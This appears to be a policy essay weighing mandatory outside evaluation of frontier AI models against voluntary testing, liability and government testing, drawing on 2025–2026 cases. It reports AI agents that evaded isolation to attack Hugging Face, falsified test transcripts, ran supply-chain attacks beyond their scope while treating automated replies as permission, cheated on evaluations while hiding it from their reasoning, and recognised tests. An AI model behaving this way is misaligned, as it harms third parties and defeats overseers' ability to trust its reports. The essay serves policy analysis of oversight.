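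Gomez and colleagues compare what such a department could examine. Model audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they need scarce specialists, can delay releases and go out of date quickly as people find new ways around safeguards. Governance audits, which check things like who can stop a launch and whether warnings reach them, cost less and stay valid for longer. Audits of access controls, monitoring and incident response fall in between. Outside evaluators have concentrated on the model, and Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone examines how well whole companies follow their safety frameworks. Internal auditors could fill that gap.

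Internal auditors would still work for the company, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that independence is hard to preserve in fast-moving firms led by their founders. Even if a developer had an employee lead the audits and hired outside specialists to help, the auditors would report to a board that looks after the company's interests, and the hospital whose network an attacker might break into would never see the findings.

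The board may also fail to act on what it learns. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine developers on evidence collected up to June 2026. They recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. They also found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, and the grades reflect its panel's judgement, but who holds a veto is a fairly factual question. An internal auditor could do little more than report such a weakness to the board. Internal audit is a good way to inform a company's leaders and partly counters groupthink, but it does not remove the conflict between the company's interests and the public's.

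### Who let outsiders in, and on what terms

Many developers also invite outsiders to test a model before release. The Future of Life Institute described these arrangements for eight developers in an earlier edition of its index, compiled when GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model. It relied mainly on the companies' own documents and survey answers.

| Developer and model | Outside testers before release | Access | Control over publication |
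|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Early versions | Testers could publish after company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named organisations, including METR and two government institutes | Early and final versions; at most, a model without safety training or filters | Company approval for pre-release work; none for independent tests of the released model |
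| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed organisations | At most, a model with its safety filters off | Google's experts rated the results and wrote the reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Unnamed | At most, a model without safety training or filters | Testers could publish after company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | An academy under China's industry ministry | At most, a model without safety training or filters | Testers could publish freely after release |
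| Meta, Llama 4; DeepSeek, R1; Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | None mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |

Five of the eight developers reported outside tests, which is a real achievement for a largely voluntary practice. But the access a developer reports is a poor guide to the quality of its testing. xAI reported longer access (over five weeks) than OpenAI (two to three weeks), but it did not name its testers. In the 2026 index, the institute's panel gave xAI a failing grade and found "gaping holes" in its evaluations of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's outside testers finished only after its staff had begun using GPT-5 widely inside the company, too late to prevent any harm from that internal use.

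Silence from the other three developers does not prove that nobody examined their models. When a company releases a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can test it without permission. The list of evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes a June 2025 entry for DeepSeek and Qwen models, marked "no company involvement". But outsiders can do this only after release, when the developer can no longer take the weights back.

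Developers have since given some evaluators much more access. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the final version, a version without guardrails and the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating developers shared their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. The exercise assessed companies rather than a particular release, and METR intended to repeat it periodically.

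In November 2026 OpenAI also announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the evaluation, the testers can see source code, training data and monitoring systems and talk to the engineers responsible. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

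This is the best evidence for the voluntary approach, since Illinois's mandate would not require any of this access to models. A company may also speak more frankly to evaluators it chooses than to those the law forces it to admit. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against blind spots and greater public trust among the benefits of such testing, so companies have their own reasons to allow it. But OpenAI signed the latest agreements after its agents had attacked another company and while it faced political pressure. It might offer less access once the pressure fades, and no law would prevent that.

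The developer usually keeps some control over what the public learns. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about it. In the Frontier Risk Report, participants approved which private information METR could disclose. As with the redacted audit reports in Illinois, readers can't tell whether a company cut a passage for security or to avoid embarrassment. Even accurate reports could make a developer's models look too safe if it commissioned ten evaluations and let the public see only the six that went well.

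### The industry's case for selective testing

The Frontier Model Forum supports outside assessment where the developer judges it useful. It says outsiders can confirm the developer's results, test the model by different methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. They are most useful when a model is close to or past a threshold for dangerous abilities, when its safeguards are new, or when the subject is highly specialised or classified. For a model far from any threshold, a limited check of the developer's work may be enough.

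The Forum has practical reasons for this restraint. Few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and without technical standards their results are hard to compare. Repeating all of a developer's tests takes time and computing power, and may require confidential methods that the developer cannot safely share. If evaluators had to examine every minor model, they would have less time for the few that could cause a disaster.

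Under the Forum's approach, the developer's own tests largely determine which models count as close to a threshold. If those tests miss a dangerous ability, the developer will see little reason to bring in outside evaluators. The outside check therefore depends on the judgement it is supposed to check. A legislature could avoid this problem and still exempt minor models by basing the requirement on something the developer can't easily misjudge, such as the computing power used in training, though this would be a cruder measure.

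### Promises under competitive pressure

A voluntary arrangement also needs to last when keeping to it hurts the company. In its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a more capable model. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Future of Life Institute's panel found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally.

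Anthropic had an understandable reason, since pausing alone might not have made anyone safer. It also rewrote the promise openly, which is better than breaking it in secret. But a pledge to pause is only useful when pausing would hurt the company, and the new terms let Anthropic avoid the harm of pausing while rivals carry on. The episode is good evidence that voluntary limits weaken under competition, but less direct evidence about outside evaluation, which burdens a company far less than a pause. The institute's panel credited Anthropic's current framework with commitments to third-party audits.

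The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a more direct test. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on September 29, 2026. Under the Accord, each company building or deploying frontier models should have internal controls that monitor its models for dangers, including cyber, biological and chemical ones. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should check them again. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure someone fixes the problems.

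The "Super Intelligence" safety accord has no penalties and names no agency to supervise compliance, according to the National Law Review. It sets no qualifications or independence standards for auditors and does not require anyone to publish their reports. It also does not specify what the board committee must do about a serious finding. Trump called the agreement morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

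Officials met representatives of the signatories on December 3 and announced a timetable. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. They also "will aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the January date. It is too early to say whether they will do all this. The public will be able to find out whether each company has hired an auditor, but perhaps not what the auditor examined or found.

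Defenders of the Accord can say that it achieved in one afternoon what Congress has not managed. It covers Meta, which had reported no outside testing of Llama 4, and the signatories can revise their standards faster than a legislature can amend a statute. It could also lead to a law, since the signatories acknowledge in the text that codifying these steps may make sense over time. The Accord already seems to have had some effect, since OpenAI has cited it as a reason for its November agreements. However, Mistral and the Chinese developers did not sign, and a signatory that abandons its commitments faces no legal consequence under the Accord.

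### What readers of a safety framework cannot check

Published safety frameworks let anyone compare what developers promise and notice when a company weakens a promise, as the institute's panel did with the pledges to pause. Publication costs little and gives outsiders no access to secrets, so a legislature might reasonably try it first, as California did in 2025.

But a framework describes what a company intends to do. Readers cannot tell from it whether the company ran the promised tests, how hard the testers tried or whether executives followed the recommendations. A developer's conclusion that its model gives an amateur no meaningful help with a pathogen could rest on a month's work by ten biologists or an afternoon's work by two engineers. A longer public report would help only where the details are safe to publish.

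Vague wording makes even an honest framework hard to check. The Future of Life Institute's panel found that frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules on who decides. xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to the decision to deploy a model. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had published no framework at all, and the panel urged Mistral to publish a full one. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Mistral told the news agency AFP that the institute's index did not suit how it develops models. Mistral has a point, since outsiders can examine its open models more freely than a closed one, but they still cannot see how the company decides that a model is fit for release.

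A transparency law can make published statements more reliable. California's SB 53 forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it protects employees who report dangers. This should deter outright lies, but it works less well against a weak test that the company describes accurately. The law also relies on employees to come forward, and the institute's panel criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. A compliance audit would check the records routinely, so the public would not have to rely on employees risking their careers.

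### Lawsuits and insurance

The economist Steven Shavell compared lawsuits with safety rules in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). If liability makes a company pay for all the harm it causes, the company will take precautions as long as they save more than they cost, and no official needs to understand its technology. Shavell noted that companies often know more about their risks than regulators do, and that courts need to act only when someone has suffered harm. Both points favour liability for AI.

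Liability does worse than regulation when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause or could escape a suit. It might escape because the harm is hard to trace, or because it is so widely spread or slow to appear that nobody sues. These problems multiply. If *H* is the harm, *A* is what the company can pay and *q* is the chance that a suit succeeds, the company can expect to bear this share of the harm:

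*q* × (the smaller of *H* and *A*) ÷ *H*

As an illustration, if an accident causes $400 billion of harm, the developer can pay only $100 billion, and the victims have an even chance of winning in court, the developer's expected liability is 0.5 × 100 ÷ 400, or 12.5%, of the harm. The threat of a suit would therefore give it a reason to spend at most about 12 cents to prevent a dollar of expected harm.

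The condition that the harm would exceed the developer's assets clearly holds for catastrophic risks but mostly fails for ordinary ones. No company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and a young developer could go bankrupt after a much smaller disaster. But Google and Meta could pay for most of the damage that AI models do today, such as a data breach or a customer's loss from bad advice.

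Some harms are harder to trace to a model than others. A hospital may never learn which model an attacker used, especially if the attacker ran an open model on a private computer, leaving the developer no records. Even a victim who identified the model might have to prove that reasonable care would have prevented the attack, and Brundage and colleagues note that the standard of care for frontier AI is unsettled. By contrast, a chatbot's conversations with a customer often leave a record that a court can read.

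The weakest claim is that suits are unlikely. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of wrongful-death claims against companies including OpenAI and Google over chatbots' conversations with people who later killed themselves. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the attack on the AI company Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". No court has yet tested these allegations, but the suits show that developers cannot count on avoiding court. Suits remain less likely when a model slightly harms each of millions of people, or when the victims live abroad and cannot afford an American lawyer.

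Shavell's conditions support relying on liability for harms that are frequent, traceable and small enough for the responsible party to pay for, and on regulation for the rare disasters that the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act address.

Some legal scholars think better liability rules could cover disasters too. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that might have become catastrophes. Suppose one kind of accident is 1,000 times as common as the $400 billion disaster it could have turned into. A court would add $400 million to the damages for each accident, so the developer would pay for the disaster in instalments before it happened. This is an ingenious way around the limit that a developer's assets place on what it can pay. But courts would have to estimate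 a probability that nobody can yet calculate, and the scheme would have no effect if a model's first serious accident was the catastrophe. It would also change the usual American practice of reserving punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct.

Insurance is another way to make developers pay now for losses they might cause later. An insurer that had to pay for accidents would charge careless developers more and might insist on inspecting them. According to Brundage and colleagues, some insurers have so far excluded harm from AI altogether because the risks are new, potentially catastrophic and poorly understood. Brundage and colleagues expect audits to supply the standardised data that insurers need to set prices. If so, insurance would depend on external evaluation rather than replace it. A law requiring developers to carry insurance could still be an alternative to an audit mandate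 if insurers demanded audits as a condition of cover. However, every policy has a limit, so the largest losses would still fall on the public.

### Testing by government institutes

Government testers have no product to sell and do not need the developers' fees. They may also know classified details about weapons that company staff will never see. The British and American institutes have tested many leading models before release, and supporters of this approach could argue that the public needs nothing more.

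One reason is that these institutes test by agreement. Before releasing GPT-5.5 in 2026, OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the model's safeguards and that its own outside testers had confirmed the repair. The UK institute could not run proper tests to verify the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The safeguards may have worked, but the public had to rely on OpenAI's statement. In June 2026 Trump ordered a scheme for the government to scrutinise frontier models before release, but participation is voluntary, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) explains.

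The US government has some power to stop a model. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to order the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, according to the Future of Life Institute. But export controls did not give the government a general right to examine models beforehand. Officials who cannot insist on proper tests may block a safe model or let a dangerous one through. The European Commission is better placed because the AI Act lets it demand access to models.

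Staffing is the other limit. The Frontier Model Forum reports that few experts combine skill at drawing out a model's abilities with deep knowledge of a field such as biology. Government institutes compete for these people with developers, which can usually pay more. The work is also continuous. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days, and developers keep changing the safeguards between releases. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors partly so that the public doesn't have to rely on governments alone for expertise and speed.

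A legislature could give its institute more money and a legal right to test. That may be good policy, but it would be a form of mandatory external evaluation, with a public evaluator, rather than an alternative to it.

### What a legal duty would add

A mandate would cover developers that do not volunteer for evaluation. The Future of Life Institute told AFP that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer its survey for the 2026 index. Some may not have thought an advocacy group's survey was worth their time. But a developer that expects an embarrassing result has the strongest reason to refuse a voluntary evaluation, so a voluntary system may miss the developers that most need testing.

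Even a mandate would do little to constrain a foreign company whose model people can download for free. It might also lead careful developers to treat the legal minimum as sufficient and stop offering evaluators the deeper access they now give by choice. The public would then learn less about those developers, although it would learn more about companies that had been reluctant to be evaluated.

A mandate would also spread the burden more evenly. Brundage and colleagues warn that when only some developers pay for audits, the responsible ones bear a cost their rivals avoid, while the public remains exposed to the least responsible. If every developer had to be audited, none could save money or time by refusing. The requirement would probably cost careless developers more, because those that already test thoroughly and keep good records would have less to change.

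Both benefits depend on a thorough examination. The institute's panel warned that the Illinois audits and the European rules will matter only if officials enforce them rigorously and don't let them become box-ticking exercises. If audits were superficial, a careless developer would get the same clean report as a careful one for much less work, and customers would have even less reason to pay for the extra care.

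## Testing whether outside evaluators find what developers miss

Companies and evaluators both like to announce successes, so examples of useful outside evaluation are easy to find. To judge an example, we can ask whether the outsiders found something the developer had not, whether the developer changed anything because of it, and whether someone would have found it anyway.

The value of a finding depends largely on whether, and how soon, someone else would have found the same flaw. Evaluators who report a flaw on Monday that the developer's staff would have found on Friday save four days of exposure. If a criminal would otherwise have been the first to find it, their report prevents everything the criminal could have done with it.

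### Weak safeguards that government testers found in 2025

The best-documented cases come from two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes CAISI's tests of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI found two security flaws that could, in some circumstances, have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. The testers first thought the product's other defences made the flaws useless, but they later found a way past those defences that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

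OpenAI calls the flaws novel and changed the product because of them. However, CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent and still found the flaws only in the released version. The case is therefore better evidence for continued testing after release than for testing before it.

In May 2025, AISI began working with OpenAI to test the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological misuse, and it continued through both launches that summer. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI changed the product, how it enforced its rules and how it trained its filters, and AISI then tested the new versions. By the end, AISI could still find general ways around the whole system, but finding them set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker first.

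Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives a similar account of filters that the company used with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Government testers found weaknesses before and after release. One finding led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards instead of fixing the single fault. A redesign takes much more work than a patch, so this is good evidence that the company took the finding seriously.

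It is harder to say whether someone else would have found these weaknesses. OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of other testing on its biological safeguards, and Anthropic pays members of the public who report faults. Anthropic says public schemes bring in many varied reports, while expert teams find subtle faults that take deep knowledge to identify. That is plausible, but neither company published how many of the government's findings its other testers had also made. OpenAI also gave AISI information and privileges that real attackers wouldn't have, and acknowledges that some of the failures would have been much harder for those attackers to reach.

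Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies. AISI and NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, welcomed the two accounts but mostly referred readers to the companies' posts. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a press release from December 2025, reports that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. They could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. Developers were also improving their safeguards for their own reasons, so the figure doesn't show how much of the gain came from outside testing.

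### Two pictures of GPT-6 Astra

AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release on September 3, 2026, and published the results on September 28. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI gave the model a security test inside a simulation and recorded whether it stayed within the test's limits. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people's systems rely on. The figure was 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity.

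Vague instructions alone do not explain the results. AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the simulation were in scope, but Astra still occasionally attacked other targets. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its written reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

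In OpenAI's own test, Astra had looked better behaved than its predecessor, Sol. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security company Socket, reports that a simulation of 54,218 tasks produced 34 serious warnings about Astra's behaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. Astra looked worse than Sol in AISI's test, but both results can be correct because the tests covered different situations. The developer's result alone would have given a misleadingly favourable impression, which makes this one of the clearest cases of outside evaluators adding something new.

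It is less clear whether OpenAI changed anything in response. Its standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, and it had released the model before AISI published. On September 9 it amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's risks and tests, to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. OpenAI did not attribute this amendment to AISI. OpenAI might also have designed a similar test itself, since AISI had published an account of a model attempting a supply-chain attack on real software during AISI's own tests in July.

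OpenAI's own staff identified Astra's hacking ability early. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached its "critical" level, based on expert assessments and internal tests from the previous few days. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests models for developers, also found a sharp increase in ability. That confirmation is useful to people who do not trust OpenAI, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had missed anything.

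### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents taking part in one of OpenAI's internal hacking tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, who spent six days on its premises examining the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

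The investigation changed the explanation of the attack. According to The Decoder, OpenAI first reported that the agents broke in to steal the solutions to a test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automated scoring worked. Protecting the answers better would not have removed that motive.

They also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. Compliance auditors who rely on records of AI tests therefore cannot assume that those records are accurate either.

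Hugging Face disclosed the breach and OpenAI later confirmed that its own agents were responsible, so the outsiders did not discover the attack. OpenAI was also running its own investigation at the time and might have reached the same conclusions without them. Its report drew partly on the outsiders' work, so they influenced the company's account of events. Their own report does not show whether they influenced the repairs, because the agreed scope excluded OpenAI's planned remedies. The scope also excluded earlier incidents during training and the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

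Wijk and colleagues are unusually open about other limits. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. They also acknowledge that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. To OpenAI's credit, it invited them back twice and supplied a broader set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps.

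METR has since called for companies to log such incidents and for independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. The Hugging Face case is better evidence for requiring this than for requiring yearly audits or tests before release.

### What the successes cannot establish

Nobody has run a controlled comparison of models with and without outside evaluation. Ideally, a researcher would randomly choose which releases outsiders examined, then compare the flaws and accidents that later came to light. There are too few major releases for this to work well, and severe accidents are too rare.

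A more practical study would borrow a method that biologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake. Suppose a developer's staff find 40 flaws in a model's safeguards and an outside team, working separately, finds 20. Ten flaws appear on both lists. The staff have found half of the outsiders' flaws, which suggests that they find about half of all flaws, so the estimated total is:

40 × 20 ÷ 10 = 80

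The two teams have found 50 different flaws, and an estimated 30 remain. Of the 20 flaws the outsiders found, the staff had missed 10. The method assumes that the teams work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Difficult flaws tend to escape both teams, so the true number remaining would probably be higher. A legislature could require developers to publish these counts, which they could do without describing any of the flaws.

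Because developers influence what evaluators publish, the public also sees a selected set of cases. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely reveals whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding. Evaluations that find nothing attract little attention, so readers do not know how many there were for each success. Some successes may also go unpublished, because a government tester's most alarming discovery about weapons may be too sensitive to release. The known cases prove that outsiders sometimes find what developers miss, but they do not show how often.

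These findings also come from favourable conditions. The evaluators were government specialists or leading researchers, and the developers had invited them. AISI and OpenAI, for example, met roughly every week in the summer of 2025. A mandate would also cover reluctant companies, and it would require many more evaluators, some of them less skilled.

None of these cases was a compliance audit or an adequacy assessment, so defenders of the Illinois audit need other evidence, such as the record of audits in other industries.

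### How scoring rules and budgets change a result

In June 2026, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and tried to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's estimates ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the tasks on which the model cheated.

Counting cheating as failure may underestimate a model that could also have done the task honestly, while counting it as success may credit the model with an ability it doesn't have. If a law imposed stricter duties on models with a time horizon above 40 hours, the same test would put the model well below that threshold under one scoring rule and far above it under another. A legislature that used such a threshold would have to choose the scoring rule in advance, and developers would have good reason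 to lobby over it.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that the task's rules or scope exclude. Every model that AISI checked for cheating attempted it at least some of the time. When AISI asked the models about their attempts, they described them as wrong less than half the time, and they often had not mentioned the cheating in their written reasoning. AISI therefore combines an automated monitor with manual review, which delays results. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated the results it publishes, but outsiders cannot easily check this.

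Evaluators must also decide how much computing power to let a model use. AISI reports on its research updates page that raising the usual limits changes how capable a model appears, how hard a task it can solve and how fast the field seems to advance. An evaluator with a small budget may therefore declare a model harmless when a well-funded attacker could make it do much more.

The tests can still be useful. A blood-pressure reading also depends on the equipment and on how the patient is sitting, so doctors follow an agreed procedure. AI evaluators have few such procedures so far. Until they have more, a mandate could require them to publish their scoring rules and budgets and to report a range of results instead of a single number.

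### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use, which AISI called the main limitation of its Astra results. This could bias results in either direction. A model might look safer than it is because its training has rewarded good behaviour in tests, so it follows the rules more closely there. It might also attack a simulated company more readily because nothing in the simulation is real, and so appear more dangerous than it is.

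It is difficult to hide a test from the system being tested. In April 2026 AISI reported on an experiment with an open-source agent in one of its closed test environments, where AISI had taken steps to conceal its own identity. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

Some behaviour also takes longer to appear than a pre-release test lasts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour review that Anthropic introduced before letting the model work as an agent more widely inside the company. The most worrying behaviour emerged only later, during monitored internal use. The institute concludes that testing before deployment remains necessary but calls for greater reliance on staged release, live monitoring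 and repeated authorisation. This favours writing the mandate as a continuing duty rather than a single examination just before launch.

### Tests that last only months, and testers who lack time

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted route for an attacker. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On December 1 it announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra had also succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

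The result does not mean that AI can break into any well-defended company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats, including that the range had no human defenders and that a network fault gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But once models solve a test every time, it can no longer measure progress or distinguish the stronger models. OpenAI had the same problem when Astra scored 100% on a public test of hacking ability. It was also concerned about contamination, meaning that the test's material might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from more recent software flaws. A law that named a particular test would therefore soon be out of date.

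Zero Energy also shows a benefit that doesn't depend on the developer's response. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that, after seeing the results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their resilience and take offline any old systems they can't properly monitor. Even if OpenAI changed nothing, potential victims learned that they needed better defences, and they could learn this only because the evaluator was free to publish.

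Evaluators have less time and fewer tests that remain useful. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers said they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before release. They often share a limited connection to the model with other testers and quickly use up their allowance. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed these problems to the voluntary system, in which evaluators have to stay on good terms with the companies that give them access.

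If Chan is right, a mandate could improve the evidence as well as make use of it, because the law could guarantee evaluators a minimum amount of time and adequate access. But it could not create more experts, and if it covered many models at once, the few who exist would be divided among more evaluations. AISI warns that pressure to work quickly may leave evaluators without enough time to verify their results.

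### When the evaluation causes the harm

Outside evaluators ran or built some of the tests in which AI agents attacked real organisations in 2026. The table draws on accounts from Wijk and colleagues, AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), OpenAI (2026) and Anthropic.

| Who ran or built the test | What happened | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face | Supposedly isolated agents found a shared channel; many had tasks that were impossible by mistake |
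| AISI | Agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs | AISI allowed internet access and had no live monitoring designed for the test |
| Irregular | A model broke into a real website with the same name as a fictional target | A configuration error connected the test to the internet |
| An outside partner, for Anthropic | Claude models got into the systems of at least three organisations, in four incidents | A configuration error connected the tests to the internet |

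AISI's incident is the most awkward for supporters of a mandate, because AISI is one of the world's most experienced evaluators. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to get it accepted. A human volunteer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The activity began on July 25, but AISI noticed it only on July 28, when its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. It then contained the incident within about an hour.

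AISI acknowledges that its design choices partly enabled the behaviour, and that it did not reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models improved. The programmer Simon Willison found it entirely unsurprising that the agents attacked real targets, given the internet access and the disabled filters.

AISI says in its defence that it exists to uncover such behaviour before more capable models are in wide use. The incident did reveal something important, but AISI's Astra tests produced similar behaviour inside a simulation, where no outsider was at risk. However, a closed simulation gives a model more clues that it is in a test, so evaluators have to give up some realism to protect the public.

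A mandate could make accidents more common by increasing the number of tests. Suppose, with invented figures, that each dangerous test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching a real organisation. The chance of at least one accident a year is about 2% with 20 tests and about 39% with 500. The quality of containment could matter more than the number of tests, however. If better containment cut the chance per test to 1 in 50,000, the yearly figure for 500 tests would fall to about 1%.

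The risk also depends on what the law requires. An auditor who reads meeting minutes cannot accidentally cause a cyberattack, and a written biology quiz poses little danger. The danger comes mainly from tests in which agents use hacking tools, particularly with their usual filters off. Rejecting a mandate would not end such tests, since OpenAI had its own reasons for running the one that led to the Hugging Face attack.

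A legislature that wants outsiders to run these tests would need to set conditions for the evaluators as well as the developers. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test and is introducing live monitoring that can block an agent's actions. OpenAI has said it will review how it agrees with outside testers on scope, isolation and stopping conditions. These are voluntary changes by two well-resourced organisations, and a mandate would bring in evaluators with less experience of containing an agent that tries to escape.

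## Choosing who evaluates and who pays

Illinois will not require its first AI audits until 2028, so the best evidence on whether mandatory outside evaluations change companies' conduct comes from other industries. Evaluations reduced pollution or injuries in some industries, but in others evaluators approved products that later failed badly. Much of the difference came from who chose the evaluators, who paid them and whether anyone reviewed their work.

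### Pollution audits in Gujarat

From 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution in its smoke and wastewater, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with a different arrangement.

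Under the old rules, audit teams needed relevant degrees and recertification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for an inaccurate report. But plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about $800, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

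The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly chose about half the plants for the new system.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned auditors at random |
| Payment | The plant paid, at a price it negotiated | A central fund paid a flat $900 |
| Checks on the auditor | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, unannounced |
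| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, $700, $800 or $1,050, depending on how well the auditor's readings matched the colleges' |

To test how honest the old audits were, the researchers also had the colleges repeat measurements at plants still under the old system, without warning the auditors. For dust from boiler chimneys, the auditors had reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59%. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' figures were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

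Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal under the old system and about 5% under the new one. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

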